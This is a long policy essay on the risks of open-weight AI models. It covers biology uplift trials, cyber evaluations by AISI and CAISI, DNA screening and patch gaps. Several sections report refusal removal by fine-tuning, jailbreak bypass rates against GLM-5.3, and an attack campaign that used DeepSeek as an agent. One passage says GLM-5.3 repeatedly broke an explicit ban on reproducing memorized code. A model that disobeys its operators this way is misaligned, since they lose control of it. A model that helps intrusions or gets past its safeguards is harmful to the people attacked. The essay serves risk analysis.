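The added risk also depends on who the attacker is. The same model might be useless to a professional virologist but very useful to a recent biology graduate. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often not saying which attackers they have in mind, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time.

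### A baseline that keeps rising

Critics of the method object that each release changes what the next one is compared with. Suppose every new open model raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by a tenth, compared with the models already available. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. But after n releases, the total is

risk = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. After 24, or two years of monthly releases, it is almost ten times as high. A policy of approving every release with a small marginal risk would have allowed this increase without anyone deciding to accept it.

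A developer can argue that it controls only its own release. If GLM-5.3 is already on thousands of machines, holding back a slightly better model protects hardly anyone. This argument is sound for a single developer but weak for a government, which can set a rule for all developers. A government would do better to compare each release with the models available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2024, and decide how large a total increase in risk it will accept.

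Closed models also count toward the baseline, but only to the extent that an attacker can get them to help. Their contribution, unlike that of open models, can shrink as providers improve their filters.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

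Researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for answering unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, using some data prepared with specialists.

For comparison, they tested the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested a version of OpenAI's closed o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it.

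The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by very little. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

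OpenAI calls a model's biological risk "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level even after the hostile training. OpenAI published the weights, which Wallace and colleagues thought might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered.

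OpenAI wanted to release the model, but its test was still more demanding than any other open developers had published. The researchers did not give rival models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. A second flaw favoured OpenAI, because the baseline rose during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, yet both counted as evidence that gpt-oss added little risk.

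### What open models know now

In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open models on four SecureBio tests. In three of them, each question lists several statements about biology or laboratory work, and the model scores only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. The fourth, World-Class Biology, asks for written answers to research problems.

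| Test | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

The experts had somewhat of an advantage on the molecular biology and pathogen tests because they answered questions chosen to match their own fields. All 13 models still beat the reference score on both tests.

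One of the 13 models was gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. The lowest score in the group was 43.2% in molecular biology and 48.3% on human pathogens, so the best open models of late 2026 were at most 16 and 13 percentage points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. That is modest progress for fifteen months. Closed models may also be improving slowly on such tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than earlier models.

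This is less reassuring because the 2025 models were already capable. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" when it released gpt-oss. Judging by CAISI's overall tests, GLM-5.2 has probably passed the level of capability at which developers of closed models added those safeguards.

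Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam came first on the pathogen test, but only 0.3 points ahead of GLM-5.2, so the rating is reasonable as a comparison. It also clearly illustrates the rising baseline, since the next developer can now compare its own model with Beam. The company has an obvious interest in a low rating, and it has put off filtering training data for particular harms until future models.

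### Whether the models answer

A model's knowledge is useful to an attacker only if the model will answer questions about it. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, which answered them more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) often made the answers less detailed.

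The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI also placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. CAISI saw more refusals, probably because its questions were more openly sensitive.

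Refusal rates matter mostly for casual misuse, because a determined attacker can get a copy of the model with the refusals removed. The model's knowledge is a better guide to severe risks.

### From answers to laboratory work

In summer 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no safety filters. The tasks used harmless stand-ins and together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

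Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) had expected 27% and 12%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results came out.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are consistent with AI users succeeding between a quarter and 2.6 times as often as the other participants. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

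AI users made somewhat more partial progress. The trial tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did not do noticeably better.

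The gains are much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so a more skilful user could presumably have got better results from them.

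Smaller studies fit this pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic that found no evidence of a benefit. In a separate Anthropic planning trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

Bad advice may explain part of the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations from Active Site's trial. In one task, participants had to plan the work on a computer before starting it in the laboratory. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got the planning step right, of whom only 12 succeeded in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked,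 which raises the laboratory success rate from 21% to 41%.

The 41% probably overstates how well the rest of the group would have done, because people who planned well may also have been better at practical work. But models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger benefit. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites research finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. Only another laboratory trial could show whether a novice could follow that guidance.

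None of these experiments comes close to making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as steps in one project. An attacker would have to obtain a dangerous organism, produce enough of it and spread it, all without getting caught. A high score on a virology test is weak evidence that a model could guide someone through all of this. The trial's low completion rate is also weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a 2026 model and a year to work.

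### What stops an attacker?

Much of the disagreement is about which stage of an attack is hardest. In simplified form,

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of getting materials × chance of doing the laboratory work × chance of an effective release

where each chance assumes that the attacker has passed the earlier stages. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%, it quadruples the chance of success. When the other three chances are tiny, four times the original risk is still very small. AI may also help at several stages, in which case the increases multiply.

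Sceptics point to the need for hands-on skill. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that weapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through experience and struggle to write down, and on organisations that can keep a skilled team together. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

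SecureBio's staff reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together very different skills. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while expert judgement takes years. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills.

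The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the participants who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even with the equipment and materials provided. Individual skills seem easier to learn than sceptics assume, but nearly everyone still fails to combine them.

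If judgement is what novices lack, AI's strength at troubleshooting becomes more worrying, because that is the kind of help an experienced colleague would give. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. This group is large, since American universities award over 130,000 degrees in biology and related fields each year, according to Jia and colleagues. The largest laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practical experience, so it provides little evidence about them.

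Almost nobody wants to carry out a biological attack. Biological agents account for only 0.02% of all terrorist attacks in history, according to a medical study cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In one of the few deadly cases, anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who would not have needed AI help. The rarity of these attacks suggests that the risk in an average year is low, but it is little help in estimating how bad the worst year could be. If very few people have both the wish and the ability to carry out such an attack, a tool that gives more people the ability could raise the risk even if nobody's intentions change.

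### How long defence takes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that defence against a new pathogen takes years, so giving defenders the same model as attackers would not protect people in time. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if others accept this argument, but the history of Covid-19 mostly supports it. Moderna designed its vaccine within days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, and it took until late 2021 for half the world's population to receive a dose.

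An estimate of "years" is therefore too pessimistic for a first vaccine but about right for protecting most people. Better models might speed up vaccine design, but that was already the fastest stage, and they would help less with trials, manufacturing and distribution. Open models trail closed ones by several months, which is far too little time for defenders to prepare a vaccine against an unidentified threat. Masks, cleaner indoor air and monitoring for outbreaks are a better use of that time because they work against many pathogens, including unknown ones.

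### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is another defence, and it works whichever model an attacker uses. Companies make DNA to order for researchers, and many already compare requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms before filling an order. In June 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA. The letter also asked that sellers be required to keep records of their sales, so that investigators could trace an order later.

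Dozens of specialists in the life sciences and national security also signed, as did the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Companies that screen carefully have a commercial reason to want a law, since screening costs money and competitors can skip it. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in February that would require sellers to check orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June that the bill was moving slowly through Congress.

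Mandatory screening should appeal to both sides of the argument over open weights. It puts the check at the point where a plan becomes a physical object, as Howard recommends, and leaves everyone free to run a model at home. Screening that stopped nine out of ten attempts would also roughly cancel the tenfold increase in risk in the example of 24 releases.

That calculation applies only to attackers who need to buy DNA from a company that screens. An American law would not bind sellers abroad, and an attacker could steal a pathogen or grow one from a natural source. Screening would also have to cover machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

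AI could also weaken the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio tests whether models will help someone get a dangerous order past it. With OpenAI's outer filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and before releasing the model, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Downloaded copies of open models get no such correction, so DNA companies need to design their checks assuming that some customers have an unrestricted model.

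## Do open models help cyber attackers or defenders more?

Supporters of open weights are more confident about hacking than about biology, because a software company can sometimes find a flaw and send out the fix within a week, while a vaccine takes months to reach most people. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many defenders can count on having one only if the weights are public. Opponents reply that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix all of them, so a tool that helps both equally still favours the attacker.

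The opponents' point is easy to put into numbers. If a system has n weak points and its owner fixes each of them with probability p, then

chance that at least one stays open = 1 − pⁿ

If a system has 100 weak points and its owner has a 99% chance of fixing each one, attackers have a 63% chance of having a way in. But if a model cuts the owner's chance of missing each weak point from 1% to 0.1%, the attackers' chance falls to 10%.

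The advantage can also shift to the defender once an attacker is inside. Getting from a first foothold to a company's valuable data may take dozens of steps, and a defender who notices any one of them can stop the intrusion. An attacker with a 95% chance of getting through each of 32 steps unnoticed completes them all only 19% of the time. Slogans about which side has the advantage are therefore of limited use. The outcome depends more on which side has the better models and how fast people repair their systems.

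### How far open models trail at hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, eight normally require more than ten years' experience, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

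AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new.

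From these results, AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate understates V4-Pro's lag on the network attack, which was more than seven months. AISI trusts the network result less than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

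Other estimates are close to AISI's. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found a lag of 5.7 months, and Barry put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

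Someone could make 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated attempts help little if the model always gets stuck in the same place. A gang that hopes to extort millions from one large company can easily afford $85. Low prices probably matter more for attacks on thousands of small targets, where each victim brings in little money.

AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders, no security software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the models would do worse against a well-run company. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend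 in hacking ability.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. The two institutes used the same simulated network and added ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack, or exploit. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The table also includes the score that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 in August, from *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

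| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in the 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% (Z.ai's own figure) | — |
| Leading American closed models, July 2026 | 76% | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once someone had got it into the network. But on ExploitBench, K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 had limited them to a few tests.

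K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not have got the same performance from them. The table therefore shows which models are better at hacking, but the gap between them is larger than the difference in how much help an attacker can get from a closed model and an open one.

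The Decoder suggests that K3 may have done poorly at exploits, despite doing well on general tests, because it was trained on answers from Anthropic's Fable. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of this practice, known as distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have contained few examples of such work. This is speculation, but if it is right, filters on a closed model also limit the hacking ability of models that other companies distill from it.

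They could not have slowed Z.ai for long. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. That kind of training doesn't require another model's answers. GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

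### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release less than five months before Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to everyone.

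Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased malicious people's ability to hack, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits when people see an open rival as dangerous. But other testers' results support much of what it found. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and independent of Anthropic, though it has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

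The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though the company had seen closed models begin to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

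The finding that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview is less certain than the finding about safeguards. Barry's Epoch AI index, which combines many hacking tests, puts GLM-5.3 at a level that closed models had reached by early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's test rates the model higher, so it seems sensible to treat near-equality as the high end of the estimates of its hacking ability.

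The bypass rates are less informative about skilled attackers than about casual ones, because a skilled attacker can use a copy of the model with its refusals removed. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and Brand discuss companies that sell online access to such copies. Customers of these companies don't need their own server, although the company can see what they are doing.

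Z.ai's most impressive claim is that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored at its launch. This claim needs more caution because CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws, and a model can be good at this without being able to turn a flaw into an attack. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also notes that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

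Memorized code may also inflate such scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently seen many of the original programs in training, and its memory of their code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, but it can't do this with a program it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same effect in closed models, so it affects estimates of any model's abilities more than the measured gap between open and closed models.

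### What is known about real attacks

Attackers use open-weight models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker who tried to break into more than 460 targets in 2026. The hacker connected DeepSeek to an agent program and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session recorded on 7 May, DeepSeek stopped pursuing one product, looked for a more promising one, and picked out systems to attack. Unit 42 found no further instructions from the hacker during these steps.

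Both automated attempts failed because the systems DeepSeek found either had the wrong settings for the attack or required a login. The hacker did better with conventional methods, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, considers the failed attempts a near miss, because systems with weaker default settings would have let DeepSeek in. It also estimates that the model did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes.

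This is poor evidence about the release of weights, because the hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own paid interface. DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account, and the campaign could have gone the same way if the company had never released any weights. The hacker also tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The case shows how much a provider's willingness to act can matter, but no provider can step in when attackers run a model on their own server.

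Unit 42 learned all this because the agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's working folder to the internet, including the attack logs and target lists. A more careful attacker would not have left these files exposed.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, considers that kind of privacy the main danger. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents that carry out break-ins with little supervision. Anthropic was able to document campaigns of this sort that used Claude because the requests passed through its servers. In June, security researchers had similar worries about how cheap GLM-5.2 made such automation, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

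### Lambert's prediction and Black October

Lambert argued on 6 October 2026 that events were proving the warnings wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that supposedly made Mythos a new class of weapon, yet more than a month after the release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He did expect more break-ins, but as an existing trend speeding up.

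Within weeks, software makers disclosed a run of critical flaws that people began to call Black October. The affected products included GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code, and PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a serious security incident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He expected a costly period in which the industry would have to change how it maintains software.

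Black October is weaker evidence against open models than its name suggests. Many of the events were disclosures, which often mean that a defender found the flaw. An increase in flaws or break-ins also doesn't show which models people used, since many attackers and defenders had access to closed models too.

But Lambert's earlier point was weak for a similar reason. When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, the victim sees an intrusion with no model's name attached. Suppose that investigators can trace one in a hundred serious attacks to a particular open model. Then

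chance of no traced case = 0.99 ^ number of attacks

and 50 serious attacks would leave no traced case about 60% of the time. The true tracing rate is unknown, and for careful attackers it could be much lower. Victims also often discover a break-in months afterwards, so a count taken in October would miss much of what happened in September.

The absence of a visible catastrophe is better evidence. If GLM-5.3 had enabled people to shut down hospitals or power stations across a country, the attack would have been obvious even if nobody knew which model was used. Lambert observed at the end of October that the trouble had so far mostly affected companies running large digital products. That counts against the most dramatic warnings, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", but not against a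 steady rise in ordinary break-ins, whose total cost could still be large.

### What defenders have found

Defenders have used the new models on a large scale. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. It rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old.

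Neither of these totals depended on public weights, though people sometimes cite them in favour of open weights. Glasswing's members used a closed model. Z.ai worked with Chinese universities and security companies to find flaws, and announced them two weeks before it published GLM-5.3. The totals show that capable models help defenders find flaws, but they are at least as consistent with giving defenders the model first as with giving it to everyone.

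*China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an intruder in July. This is much better evidence for public weights, because the closed models had refused the work. Among defenders, public weights most help those whom closed models refuse and those who can't get into a restricted programme. An open model that is six months behind adds little for a large bank with access to the best closed models, but more for a criminal whom every closed provider would ban.

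Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. These alternatives reduce the harm of releasing any single model, since determined attackers had other options, as well as the harm of withholding one from defenders.

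Defenders who adopt GLM-5.3 have to worry about whether it will follow their instructions. Irregular explicitly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. An attacker may not mind an agent that breaks rules, but a hospital that uses one to look for weaknesses in its own network could end up with a broken patient database.

### How fast the fixes reach users

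Each flaw that defenders find creates work before it makes anyone safer. Somebody has to confirm it, write a fix and get the fix onto every affected machine. Meanwhile, a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Security specialists call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap, and roughly

days exposed = days until users have the fix − days an attacker needs to build an exploit

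When an expert needed several weeks to build an exploit from a fix, updating a browser every fortnight left users at little risk from most attackers. If a model can build the exploit in two days, users who wait a week for the fix are exposed for five days.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone could have lost files from their computer just by opening a malicious web page. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

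Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so a beginner could not have got the same result for $1,000. But a criminal group would have to pay the larger sum only once. A similar effort against Chrome also cost about $100,000, and it failed. Ament and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They say Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot has since released, may be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

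The attacks on the most recent versions relied on an additional, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October. Both Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers also keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

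Defenders have their best chance with software that updates itself. One company can permanently remove a flaw from hundreds of millions of browsers, including flaws that attackers might have spent money to find. If good models find flaws faster than programmers create new ones, self-updating software should eventually become harder to attack, even when everyone has the same model.

PHP is in a worse position, because thousands of separate website owners and hosting companies have to install each update. PHP's maintainers fixed two critical flaws on 21 October. On 19 November they fixed another, which a security company had found and reported, and rated it 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News (2026) warned that servers updated in October would remain exposed until their owners updated them again. Some owners will not have noticed that they needed the second update.

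### Who gets the model first

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. The lag runs from the day an ability first appears in a closed model to the day anyone can download a model that has it. For exploit-building at roughly the level of Mythos Preview, it lasted 143 days, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, if Anthropic's comparison of the two models is right.

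A window of that length is useful to a company like Mozilla, which can complete several rounds of finding flaws and shipping fixes before the window closes. Its value depends on who has access during those months. Glasswing's members could search their own products and much widely used open-source software, but a small firm with its own booking system may have had no suitable model until August, when attackers got the same one. Giving more defenders access during the window would help such firms more than a longer window without access.

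Holding back one model does not guarantee defenders time to prepare, either, because that time lasts only until another developer with the same ability publishes. Z.ai caught up on Anthropic's measure in less than five months and then chose to publish its model.

### Machines that nobody updates

Some machines will stay vulnerable however long defenders have to prepare. A factory controller or a hospital scanner may run for twenty years on software whose maker has stopped issuing fixes or gone out of business. Better models find more flaws in that software, but the owner has no way to repair them, and each new open release makes them easier to exploit. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase within months of Mythos Preview's announcement, with a risk of large disruptions to essential services.

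This is where open models most clearly favour attackers. Supporters of open models reply that withholding weights would only delay the problem. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, and should focus on securing systems. It calls the attempt to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That may be true over several years, but even a one-year delay is valuable if the owners of old machines use it to replace or isolate them. The delay achieves very little if they do nothing.

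INL, the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, doubts that defenders can rely indefinitely on staying more skilled than attackers, an effort it compares to running on a treadmill. Old equipment can instead be protected in ways that don't depend on having the better model. A water company that cannot update a pump controller can disconnect it from the internet, or fit a mechanical valve that limits the pressure whatever the software does. These measures work equally well against open and closed models, but someone has to pay for an engineer to visit every pumping station.

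## Do the catastrophic risks outweigh the value of open access?

Few defences work as completely as taking an old pump off the internet, so developers and governments still have to decide which models are worth the risk of publishing. The main argument against publishing the most capable ones has four steps:

1. Publishing a model's weights adds only a modest benefit over the next-best access, such as a paid interface or an older open model.
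2. Publishing them also adds some chance of a catastrophe.
3. The loss would be vast, and nobody can undo the release.
4. So developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models.

Open models are useful even on this argument, which concerns only what one more release adds. For a very large model, the evidence on use suggests that most customers would lose little without it. But the fourth step follows from the other three only if the added chance of catastrophe is high enough to outweigh the benefit.

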